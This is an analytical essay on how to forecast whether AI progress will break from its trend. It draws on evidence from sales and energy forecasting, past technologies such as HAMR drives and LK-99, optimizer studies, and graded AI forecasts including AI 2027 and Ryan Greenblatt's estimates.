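A follow-up experiment, *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000), tested three remedies. Accuracy improved when people had to ask to change the statistical forecast, and when they had to record a reason for changing it. Asking them for the size of the change instead of a new forecast worked less well. Having to record a reason seems to help, perhaps because people then leave more forecasts alone. Few companies appear to do this properly. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of respondents claimed to record their reasons, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.

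Optimism doesn't explain all of the errors, because people in *Forecasting from time series subject to sporadic perturbations* forecast too low during promotions and too high in normal periods. They seem to have blended the two kinds of period. They had no sales department to please, which may be why they differed from the company planners. If AI forecasters behave similarly, they will overreact to most proposed breakthroughs and underreact to the rare ones that matter.

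### Six conditions for forecasting a break

Economists have also studied how to forecast a structural break, a lasting change in the process behind the data. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, list six conditions for forecasting a break successfully and illustrate them with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Forecasters can apply the same conditions to the claim that better RL environments will speed up AI progress.

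1. **The break is predictable.** Something must cause it, early enough to be useful. An undersea earthquake caused the tsunami, and AI companies pay for training environments well before they release the resulting models, so this condition seems to hold. But Castle and colleagues add that a break in the outcome requires a break in its cause, so environments would have to start improving faster than usual.

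2. **Relevant information exists.** AI companies can try new environments on small models before a large training run, and the results are evidence about the effect. So this condition probably holds too, though small trials may not predict what happens at full size.

3. **The forecaster has the information in time.** Instruments that detect tsunamis existed in the Pacific in 2004 but not in the Indian Ocean. Castle and colleagues also imagine a Maori looking out to sea in October 1769, who could not have predicted Captain Cook's arrival, while an observer on the Moon with a good telescope could have. Staff at an AI company have the telescope for their own next model. Most other people learned about the first reasoning models when OpenAI released them.

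4. **The forecasting model uses the information.** A line fitted to past scores has no term for the quality of environments, and the studies of AI progress discussed earlier don't supply the figures needed to add one.

5. **There is a workable way to choose the model beforehand.** Physics settles how a wave crosses an ocean. No comparable theory says how AI capability responds to its inputs, and even for past scores, Epoch AI could not determine which of several curves was right.

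6. **The forecast is accurate enough to use, with a reliable measure of its uncertainty.** If the contribution of environments doubled, the rough range worked out earlier was an extra 1.4 to 7 points a year on a trend of 14. The low end would be hard to notice, while the high end would make progress half as fast again.

The argument about environments probably meets the first two conditions, meets the third for insiders, and fails the rest. A physicist predicting nuclear weapons in 1940 was in a much stronger position on the fourth and fifth, because they could calculate how much energy the reaction would release, though not when the bomb would be built.

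Castle and colleagues don't claim that all six are often met, and they have no clear-cut example of anyone in economics forecasting a break before it happened. Some causes of the 2007–2009 financial crisis were visible in advance, such as risky mortgages and heavy borrowing, but banks' hidden loans came to light only later. Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy depended on a policy decision that could have gone the other way. A trusted warning of a crisis can also lead people to prevent it, and a trusted warning of very rapid AI progress might lead people to prevent that too.

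Forecasters who don't predict a break can still try to recognise it soon after it starts. In *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry look for a run of forecast errors that all have the same sign and keep growing. They first correct the forecast for the recent errors, then replace the correction with a new trend. If progress on the ECI doubled from 14 to 28 points a year and records kept coming about every 53 days, the first three records would be about 2, 4 and 6 points above the old trend line. After a one-time jump of 4 points, all three would be about 4 points above it. Individual scores are uncertain by several points, so a forecaster would need more than three records to distinguish these patterns with confidence.

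The sales data suggest that waiting like this improves forecasts. When planners adjusted a forecast in the same direction as the latest movement in sales, the median error fell by 6.1 percentage points if sales had risen and by 12.1 if they had fallen. Adjustments against the latest movement made little difference to the error. Fildes and colleagues suspect that in the successful cases, the event that prompted the adjustment had already begun to affect sales.

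### Trends against experts in energy costs

Forecasts of energy technology costs are more relevant to technological progress than forecasts of monthly sales. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared expert estimates with forecasts from simple trend models. They made each trend forecast using only data from before a given past year, then checked both kinds of forecast against actual costs in 2019. They could do this for six technologies.

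Meng and colleagues used two kinds of trend. Under Moore's law, in the general form they use, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If each doubling cuts cost by 20%, then after eight years cost falls to 64% of its starting level if production doubles every four years, and to 41% if it doubles every two. Wright's law therefore lets a forecaster include one mechanism, faster deployment, without adding a guess to the trend, but only if the forecaster gets the growth of production right.

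Overall, the trend models beat the experts. The models' ranges contained the actual 2019 costs more often, and their central forecasts were closer. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts of 2030 costs, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', which is worrying given the experts' record. The experts also forecast smaller cost reductions than the models did for more modular technologies (those built from many small identical units) and larger reductions for less modular ones.

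But for almost every technology, costs fell further than either the experts or the models had predicted. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, caused by widespread policies and social and market forces. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* describes a similar bias in traditional energy-economy models, which combine assumptions about technology, prices and policy. According to its summary, those models systematically overestimated the costs of renewable energy and underestimated how much of it people would build.

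So in energy, unlike in sales, adjusting the trend towards faster progress would usually have improved the forecast, and anyone who foresaw the effect of the policies would have had a good reason to do it. But the experts as a group didn't make that adjustment, and following them would have made the forecasts worse.

The weight this evidence deserves depends on how many independent cases it contains. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, reports the researchers' caution that they studied one particular period and a set of correlated technologies. If the same policies drove down the cost of several technologies, the six underestimates are closer to one independent case than to six.

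### How closely AI resembles sales and energy

The sales studies address this question more directly, because the planners saw a forecast and chose to change it. The energy experts gave their own estimates, so their errors are better evidence of how experts compare with a trend than of how well they correct one. However, the energy forecasts were more like AI forecasts, because they covered several years and a technology that many organisations were improving. The forecasts in the main sales study covered only the next week or month.

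Sales planners had several advantages over AI forecasters. Their own companies scheduled the promotions, similar promotions had happened before, and the results came in within weeks. They still overdid upward changes, partly because they kept poor records and couldn't easily see which of their past changes had worked. Someone who overrides an AI trend waits a year or more for the result and may make only a handful of such forecasts in a career.

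The planners also had more to correct, because their software was often poor. At the retailer, the computer's forecasts were less accurate than repeating the latest sales figure. Some of the gains from overriding may therefore have come from correcting a bad baseline. The ECI trend has predicted recent record scores fairly well, so an expert has less to correct, at least over a year or so. Over longer periods, the energy cases are a reason for more caution about the trend itself, since the models there missed a change that affected the whole sector despite a good record.

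Evidence from sales and energy forecasting makes it reasonable to start by giving a stated reason for faster AI progress less weight than its author does. This discount should be smaller when the reason is rare, decisive and already confirmed, or when the first results have begun to move in the predicted direction. The evidence from these two fields doesn't cover AI experts forecasting AI, so where those experts have a track record, that record is better evidence.

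## How often have promising technologies delivered the promised speed-up?

How much to discount a proposed reason for faster progress depends on how such reasons have turned out before. The most useful past cases have a dated claim, a measured trend to compare it with, and a known outcome. The date matters because people can otherwise say the speed-up is still coming, and the trend is needed to tell a speed-up from ordinary progress.

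A promised speed-up can fail to appear because the technology never works, because it works years late, or because it merely sustains the trend as gains from older methods run out. A forecaster who expected faster progress is wrong in all three cases, but engineers who believed in the technology are wrong about it only in the first.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis searched six major basic science journals from 1979 to 1983 for every paper that clearly said its finding promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They found 101 and checked what had become of each by October 2002.

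Most of the findings had not been tested in a published randomised trial. Of the 27 that had, 19 had at least one favourable trial. Five findings had led to a treatment licensed for clinical use, and only one of those treatments was in wide use. A finding with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely ever to get one. Findings moved to human studies about eight times as fast when the paper had an author who worked in industry, though companies may simply have been involved in the more practical ideas.

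Twenty years may be too short a period to judge whether a discovery will succeed. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites a median of 24 years from a basic discovery to the first highly cited human study, among discoveries that led to such a study. A few of the 101 may therefore have succeeded after 2002.

People also seem to have been poor at choosing which ideas to pursue. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a review of 1,026 stroke treatments that researchers had tried in animals. The treatments that went on to human testing had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as those that didn't.

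Medicine has no single score like the ECI, so none of this shows whether a finding sped up medical progress relative to its trend. But a treatment that nobody uses can speed up medicine only indirectly, through later research, so the share of findings that produced a speed-up is probably below the 5% that led to a licensed treatment.

### The disk drive that stayed a year away

Disk drives do have a long measured trend in density, the number of bits a manufacturer can fit on a square inch of disk. According to the Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit sq in*, density rose from 2,000 bits in 1957 to a trillion in 2015. That is 41% a year, or a doubling about every two years.

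The rate varied a lot around this average. In the 1990s, manufacturers adopted magnetoresistive heads, which read a disk by sensing how its magnetic field changes the electrical resistance of a sensor. The heads helped raise growth for a while to 60% a year, a doubling every 18 months. The museum also credits film disks and better interfaces, so it isn't clear how much the heads contributed alone.

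By 2014, growth had slowed to about 15% a year, and the industry expected heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) to revive it. As bits get smaller, ordinary warmth can flip them and corrupt the data. Manufacturers can use a material that resists flipping, but then the write head is too weak to record on it. A HAMR drive heats each spot with a laser just before writing so that the head can record on it, and the bit becomes stable once the spot cools.

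AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014) describes an industry consortium's plan for storage density to grow 30% a year, which would bring drives of 100 terabytes (TB) by 2025. The largest drives at the time held 10 TB. DSHR's Blog (2015) reports a similar forecast that Robert Fontana of IBM presented that year. He expected the slow growth to continue until 2017 and then accelerate to 30% a year. Many AI forecasts also assume that the current trend will continue until some date and that progress will be faster after it.

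The arrival date kept moving.

| Forecast made in | By | HAMR drives expected |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Seagate | about 2009 |
| 2013 | Seagate | 2014 |
| 2013 | Western Digital | 2016 |
| 2014 | Industry consortium | about 2017 |

AnandTech's *Hard Disk Drives with HAMR Technology Set to Arrive in 2018* gave the next date, 2018. In the March 2026 slides *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era*, Jon Trantham of Seagate said the company had been shipping HAMR drives in volume for more than 15 months. So volume shipments began around the end of 2024, about 15 years after the date in the 2008 roadmap.

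A forecaster could have predicted this in 2013. Seagate's expected date had slipped five years in five years, and if that continued, HAMR would still be a year away in 2018. The storage researcher David Rosenthal described a second clue in *Dr. Pangloss and the Road-Maps* (2013), a post on DSHR's Blog. Both companies were preparing to sell "shingled" drives, whose tracks overlap like roof tiles. These drives can't rewrite a small piece of data in place, so they need either new software in every operating system or extra memory in the drive. Rosenthal pointed out that nobody would go to that trouble for a single year's benefit. A company's spending on a fallback can be better evidence of what it expects than its roadmap.

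The speed-up also fell short. The generation of HAMR drives before 2026 held 30 to 36 TB, about a third of what the roadmap promised for 2025. Seagate (2026) then announced a 44 TB drive, in production with two large cloud companies, that has ten disks, or 4.4 TB per disk. The 8 TB drive that Trantham (2016) used to illustrate the consortium's roadmap had six disks, or 1.3 TB per disk. Capacity per disk grew 3.3-fold in ten years, about 13% a year. At 30% a year it would have grown nearly 14-fold.

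HAMR came late and so far has roughly sustained the slow trend it was meant to replace. It may do better, since Western Digital's *The HAMR Future* cites an industry projection of about 20% a year. But in *The nanomarvels enabling the AI era*, Seagate expects to have 100 TB drives ready for customers to test around 2032, using disks of about 10 TB each. Growing from 4.4 TB to 10 TB per disk in six years takes 15% a year, the rate HAMR was supposed to double. Before that, Seagate aims to send customers a 50 TB drive for testing in late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Seagate aims to launch 50TB HAMR hard drives in 2027* (2026).

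The forecasts also underestimated the older technology. eTeknix's *Seagate Roadmap Reveals 100TB HAMR HDDs by 2025* describes a plan to retire conventional recording by about 2020, when it would top out at 16 TB. Western Digital has since pushed a version of it to 30 TB, or 40 TB with shingling, and sees a way to 60 TB. HAMR's contribution is its lead over these drives, and Seagate's 44 TB HAMR drive leads the 40 TB drive by only 10%. Tom's Hardware, in *Seagate begins shipping 44TB hard drives with HAMR tech to data centers*, believes that Seagate's drive isn't shingled. If so, the fairer comparison is with the 30 TB drive, and the lead is 47%.

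### Five weeks of LK-99

In July 2023, three researchers in South Korea reported that LK-99, a lead-based compound, was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to at least 400 K (127°C). The Scanalyst forum thread *Room Temperature, Ambient Pressure Superconductivity* quotes the claim. The reported temperature was more than three times the record set by cuprate superconductors in 1988. The claim wasn't absurd, since the cuprates had been a surprise too.

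Within days, people could bet on whether LK-99 worked. At the end of July, two very large markets were within one percentage point of each other. In Astral Codex Ten's *Surely Nobody’s Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck*, the blogger Scott Alexander took this as an encouraging sign that the markets were working, because he thought the question was really difficult and had no obvious prior. Prices later peaked between 40% and the 50s, then fell to between 5% and 10% by 28 August. In *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023), Alexander wrote that LK-99 didn't work and that the markets had been "dumb". He now thought prices had followed the excitement in the media, while the best physicists he knew had been sceptical throughout.

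The outcome alone doesn't prove him right, because an event with a 40% chance should fail to happen 60% of the time. His better evidence is that on Manifold, a play-money market, the biggest bets against LK-99 came from people with strong forecasting records, while the biggest bets in favour came from people without them. Real-money markets reached about the same prices, so carelessness with play money doesn't explain the error, though two markets can also agree because their traders read the same news.

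Forecasts were lower on stricter questions than in the big markets, which asked whether any replication would succeed and so could have resolved to "yes" because of one laboratory's mistake. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 417 people together put the chance at 10% for *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery* (2023). A later question, *Will any peer-reviewed replication attempt before 2025 confirm the discovery* (2023), ended at 0.1%, and both questions resolved to "no".

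Alexander may have been too quick to say there was no obvious prior. The Scanalyst thread's full title ends with "This Time for Real?", which suggests that there had been earlier claims of room-temperature superconductivity. A forecaster could have started by counting how many of those had survived.

### Two speed-ups in the 1990s

Chip progress and American productivity growth both sped up in the mid-1990s. In its 1994 roadmap, the American chip industry assumed that a new generation of chips would arrive every three years, as in the past. Each generation had smaller features, measured in micrometres (µm), so more transistors fitted on a chip. The dates in the third column are approximate because manufacturers reached each size at different times.

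| Feature size | Expected in the 1994 roadmap | In production | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 µm | 1998 | 1997 | 1 |
| 0.18 µm | 2001 | 1999 | 2 |
| 0.13 µm | 2004 | 2001 | 3 |

The lead grew by a year with each generation because the slope of the trend had changed: the industry had moved from a three-year cycle to a two-year one. Engineers who knew more about chips than almost anyone wrote the roadmap, yet they missed this change and then expected it to end too soon. The 1999 edition put the following generations three years apart again, but Intel kept introducing a new one about every two years until around 2014. The economist Dale Jorgenson made the faster cycle central to his explanation of American growth in 2001, when it was already several years old.

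The economic historian Paul David correctly identified why computers would be slow to raise productivity before the speed-up came. Computers had spread through American offices for years with so little effect that the economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In 1990, David pointed out that factories had needed decades to reorganise around electric motors, and he expected firms to need a long time to reorganise around computers too. Productivity growth then roughly doubled, to nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004. David's argument gave a good reason to expect a speed-up, but no way to predict whether it would start in 1995 or 2005.

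Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, got the timing right by watching for the change. In 1996 he argued that productivity was already growing faster than the official figures showed, and he resisted raising interest rates. He was judging the present, which is easier than forecasting, but he did so early enough to be useful.

Few people foresaw the end of the productivity boom. In 2004, Jorgenson and two colleagues forecast productivity growth of about 2.6% a year for the next decade, but the actual rate was about half that. The economist Robert Gordon had argued in 2000 that the gains came mostly from making computers and other durable goods, and that the internet didn't compare with electricity or the car. Over the next four years the gains spread to other industries and he looked wrong, but his argument looked much better in the decade after that.

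The two cases are closer to one success than to two, because faster progress in chips made computers cheaper, which contributed to the rise in productivity.

### Claimed gains in training AI

Machine learning has the most relevant record, since its researchers constantly publish methods that are supposed to make training more efficient. Other researchers can test each method by training models with and without it.

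Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) did this for optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of training text. Most developers had long used one called AdamW, and papers about its rivals typically claimed that they trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten rivals on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

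They defined the speed-up by the amount of text needed. If a new optimizer reaches some error rate after 10 billion tokens (pieces of words) and AdamW would need 14 billion, the speed-up is 1.4. To estimate how many tokens AdamW would need for any error rate, they fitted a curve to its results at several amounts of text.

Much of the claimed gain came from a badly tuned baseline. The most important setting to choose for an optimizer is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Several of the papers had run AdamW with settings from the GPT-3 training recipe. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, a model of 100 million parameters trained up to twice as fast. If tuned AdamW needs 10 billion tokens and untuned AdamW needs 20 billion, a new optimizer that needs 10 billion looks twice as fast as the untuned baseline but is no faster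 than tuned AdamW.

Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer separately and found that none was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The earlier claim closest to the measured result was 1.4 times, in a paper on an optimizer called Soap, whose researchers were among the few who had tuned AdamW independently. A forecaster who can't rerun an experiment can still check how thoroughly the researchers tuned the baseline.

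The remaining gain shrank as models grew. The best optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 130 million parameters, 1.3 times at around 500 million, and only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At 1.2 billion, the models trained with them did no better on standard tests than those trained with AdamW. Models trained with Muon, one of the best rivals, averaged 67.0%, and models trained with AdamW averaged 67.2%. If the curves fitted to these results hold, Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Researchers with small budgets therefore test on small models, where this kind of gain is largest.

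Greenblatt equated a fourfold gain in effective compute with half a year of progress. On that scale, doubling training efficiency equals three months of progress, and a 1.1-fold gain equals less than two weeks.

However, leading AI models are far larger than anything Wen and colleagues trained, and the decline may not continue. The best optimizers helped more when models were trained on more text per parameter, and companies often train on a lot of text. The developer of Kimi K2, a very large model, chose a variant of Muon, so at least one company thought the change worth making. Some improvements also become more valuable at larger sizes, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

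Changes to the Transformer itself have done even worse in independent tests. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues tried more than 40 published modifications in a single codebase, mostly on a model of about 220 million parameters. Most of the claimed gains disappeared or were no bigger than the differences between repeated runs of the same model.

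*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeats the exercise with 20 newer modifications on models of 1.2 billion parameters. When researchers test 20 useless changes at the usual 5% threshold, about one will look useful by luck, so the study used a stricter threshold. Only two modifications passed. One of them then broke down at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts, at about the same point in training. So at most one of the 20 both passed the test and trained reliably at the larger size.

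These failure rates may be somewhat too high. Both studies trained every modification with the same recipe, and Wen and colleagues showed that shared settings can disadvantage a new method. Lion, one of the rival optimizers, works best with about six times AdamW's weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small). If some modifications also need different settings, a shared recipe would understate their benefit.

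Most of the modifications, like LK-99, did not work outside the original experiment. The better optimizers worked, but the speed-up was much smaller than their inventors claimed. AI developers have been adopting small gains like these for years, so these gains help sustain the trend.

### Famous cases and the rest

HAMR and LK-99 are well known because they disappointed people, and the faster chip cycle because it happened. Counting such cases gives no usable success rate, because enthusiasts and sceptics can both find plenty of examples to support their view, and hardly anyone remembers modest claims that turned out half right.

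The samples of biomedical papers and Transformer modifications are better evidence, because the researchers didn't choose them for their fame. Together they suggest that a promising published idea has perhaps a 1% to 10% chance of delivering a clear practical benefit. The rate for ideas that people are merely excited about is probably lower, because ideas that fail in the first experiment mostly go unpublished and so don't appear in these samples.

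A field can progress quickly even if each idea is unlikely to work. If it tries 20 independent ideas in a year and each has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64%. A field with hundreds of ideas can expect several successes every year, so a forecaster can doubt nearly every proposed breakthrough and still expect the trend to hold.

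## How have forecasts of faster AI progress turned out?

To judge how well people forecast the pace of AI as a whole, we need predictions they wrote down in advance, with a date, a measurable claim and preferably a probability. The record of single ideas in medicine, disk drives and machine learning doesn't provide this. Stories about past breakthroughs are easier to find, but the most famous ones don't include such a prediction.

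### Three supposed breaks

Greenblatt's short list of massive breaks begins with AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest in labelling photographs. The best program had mislabelled 28.2% of the images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 points in a year. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. At the old rate, that 9.4-point gain would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so AlexNet came about three years early. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also gives estimates of four years early using a logarithmic scale and six using the reciprocal of the error rate. All three estimates fall short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump.

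All three figures are shaky, because the old rate comes from a single step between two contests. They also leave out the later progress, as other entrants switched to neural networks and the winning error rate fell to 3.6% by 2015. The error rate had been on course to halve about every eight years, but after AlexNet it halved about every 16 months. Greenblatt and AI Impacts can both be right, because AlexNet was a modest jump in performance followed by a large increase in the rate of progress. Nobody could have inferred that increase from the 2012 result alone.

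Greenblatt's other candidate, the training of ever larger models on general text, is harder to check. OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018, and METR's time horizons only go back to models from 2019, so they can't show whether GPT-1 broke an earlier trend. A reader of his Redwood Research essay argued that both events had more to do with hardware than with algorithms. AlexNet's developers moved the work to graphics chips, and the later GPT models needed funding for thousands of chips working together. If the reader is right, anyone looking for the next break in the trend should watch chips and budgets as well as research papers.

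The reasoning models of late 2024 are not on Greenblatt's list, but their effect is the best measured of the three. They put the ECI about nine months ahead of its previous trend, and the index has since grown roughly twice as fast.

At least one person identified the cause beforehand. In June 2024, three months before the first reasoning models came out, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI would gain enormously from learning to think about a problem for much longer. But he counted this among the improvements that would keep AI on an already steep trend, and didn't predict that the trend would become steeper. Staff at OpenAI presumably knew more, but they had little reason to publish a forecast.

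### A speed-up with a mechanism and a date

The clearest test of a forecast based on a mechanism began around February 2025. Epoch AI's *AI progress is about to speed up* argued that progress since GPT-4 had been slow because companies had hardly increased the computation they used for training. xAI had just released Grok 3, trained with over ten times as much computation as GPT-4, and other companies were expected to follow within the year.

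The essay also estimated the size of the effect, assuming that better methods double training efficiency every five months, a rate at the high end of Epoch's estimates. A tenfold increase in computation is 3.3 doublings, so it equals about 17 months of better methods. Adding the ten months of ordinary improvement left before the end of 2025 gives 27 months of progress in ten months, or 2.7 times the recent pace.

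It then gave median forecasts for two benchmarks at the end of the year. At about the same time, 421 people answered a survey on five benchmarks, including those two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the survey's answers with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Survey median | Speed-up forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 90% | 80.9% |
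| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 75% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | – | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | – | 1.13 |

The speed-up forecast was for gains of 18 points on SWE-bench Verified and 51 on FrontierMath. The actual gains were 9 and 17, a half and a third of the forecast. Shortfalls of this size are roughly what one would expect if progress had not sped up, though percentage scores are a poor measure of how far models have progressed. Flawed or nearly impossible problems may also have held down the SWE-bench score. Together, all the models Epoch had run on it had solved only 87% of the problems.

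The larger models did come, but without the expected jump. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, another very large model, the same month. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), written that May, Greenblatt wrote that neither GPT-4.5 nor Grok 3 seemed much better than models trained with far less computation. Companies were getting more from reinforcement learning on smaller models. *AI in 2025* (2025) compares the industry to a driver who avoided the wall by finding an easier detour. The ECI kept rising at about 15 points a year. The forecaster had identified a real mechanism and estimated its effect in a sensible way, but companies put their effort into a different approach that produced larger gains.

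The same essay was too pessimistic about long projects. It predicted that AI would remain poor at staying coherent over them, and that another two years of progress would probably not be enough to fix this. By December 2025, programmers were letting Claude Opus 4.5 work unsupervised on sizeable projects, as the podcast host Rob Wiblin recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026).

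The 421 survey respondents forecast benchmark results well without elaborate arguments. Their least accurate forecast was for Cybench. Few explained their answers, but those who did often failed to extend the existing trend or assumed that companies would avoid publishing alarming scores. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this soonest gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate.

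Revenue, by contrast, far exceeded the median forecast, even though the forecasters were an unusually optimistic group. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. But many forecasters had also extended a trend, assuming that revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, and it grew about 4.8-fold.

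### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found that their probabilities differed on whether an AI system built before the contest would reach gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Early in 2022, Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard.

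Yudkowsky had called this result at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so it should double a neutral observer's odds that Yudkowsky's way of judging such questions is the better one. Somebody who started at even odds would move to two to one, or 67%. That is useful evidence from one event, but an equally strong result in Christiano's favor would cancel it.

Google DeepMind's systems came within a point of gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad a year before AI reached gold-medal level, so the later result doesn't show that progress was sudden. This supports Christiano's view that a weaker version usually comes first, although the probability he gave for gold was too low.

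Other forecasters had given even lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Both groups also gave fairly low probabilities to the scores that AI later reached on standard tests of mathematics and language.

AI's progress in biology also exceeded some forecasts. In the survey of 421 people, the median estimate was a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025, and the company did raise it. Epoch AI mentions a study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI could help people in biology.

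The tournament's participants mostly seem to have expected less than continued fast progress would have brought, so their underestimates don't show that forecasters should add a breakthrough to the trend. They were also forecasting three years ahead, so even a small error in the rate had time to grow. They might have done much better by extending the trend, although a trend line drawn in 2022 would not have included the faster growth that began in 2024.

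### AI 2027 after its first year

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027 and rapidly becomes far more capable than people. Early in 2026, the group checked the scenario's numerical predictions by calculating how fast each quantity had actually changed compared with the predicted pace.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that AI progress overall moved at about 65% of the pace the AI 2027 scenario predicted. Because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, the group averaged within each category first, which gives 58% to 66%. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

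| Quantity | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph the group originally published, which contained an error. The 66% figure seems the fairer score, since the published graph was the forecast people read, though the 104% figure is more informative about whether the underlying model was any good.

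The group used the overall score to adjust its dates. April 2025 to the beginning of 2027 is 21 months. At 65% of the predicted pace, the same progress would take 32 months, which moves the start of the takeover from January 2027 to the end of that year. The same adjustment moves the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

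This calculation assumes that the scenario will remain too fast by the same factor as in its first year. But the events of 2025 mostly tested the scenario's baseline. In the scenario, progress beats the trend because AI speeds up AI research, and most of that effect comes in 2027. So the 65% grade is weak evidence about whether that will happen.

The scenario does make one early prediction about the mechanism, that AI will make research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, estimated that AI was making coding about twice as fast, with 1.04 times as something like a lower bound. The speed-up for research as a whole should be smaller, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run. The predicted speed-up therefore looks likely to arrive late.

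The group also judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on pace, such as AI agents that impress people but often bungle tasks. This is weaker evidence. A reader objected that the scenario described companies updating their models "frequently" without defining the word, so almost any outcome could count as a match.

### A forecaster who changed his mind twice

Greenblatt's forecasts are unusually useful because he repeatedly estimated the chance that AI will be able to do all of AI research and development by the end of 2028. The last column below shows each estimate as a constant yearly chance over the time then remaining.

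| When he gave the forecast | Chance by the end of 2028 | Equivalent chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about 25% | 7% |
| August 2025 | about 15% | 5% |
| Spring 2026 | about 26% | 10% |

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt took seriously the idea that a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning (RL) would push progress above the trend. If it had, time horizons might have reached eight hours by August, but the record that month was 137 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had been only somewhat faster than usual, and he lowered his forecast. In September he also argued that the trend already included better RL environments, and admitted that he had been too optimistic in January even given what he knew then.

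Greenblatt then expected horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years, which would multiply them by about 20. But in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he reports that the doubling time for 2025 as a whole was roughly three and a half months. At that rate, horizons would grow more than 100-fold in two years. METR's estimates had passed eight hours by February 2026, so the horizon that hadn't appeared by August arrived about half a year later, after Greenblatt had stopped expecting such fast progress.

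In the spring of 2026 he said his probability had nearly doubled, from about 15% to just under 30%. The exact increase depends on the milestone. He gives 30% for the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020, and perhaps 26% for full automation, where losing the researchers would slow the work by only about 5%. He calls his guesses unstable, and nobody can score them before the end of 2028.

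The biggest error he identifies is about software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas. He had expected the 50% time horizon on these to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thinks it is around 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100 times. With a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks, four times as long is 48 hours, a little over a working week, and 20 times is 240 hours, or six working weeks.

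Greenblatt based this partly on his own trials. He built software to organise many AI agents and gave them two projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was poor. They did much less well on an AI research task, which was to improve something that experts had already optimised. There they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, and had trouble finding good ideas and choosing between them.

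His explanation is that when work is easy to check, the check helps in two ways. Developers can use it to train a model, and the model can use it while working, by writing tests, finding what fails and trying again. A bad decision matters less when the next test will expose it. He writes that he had not properly allowed for this double benefit.

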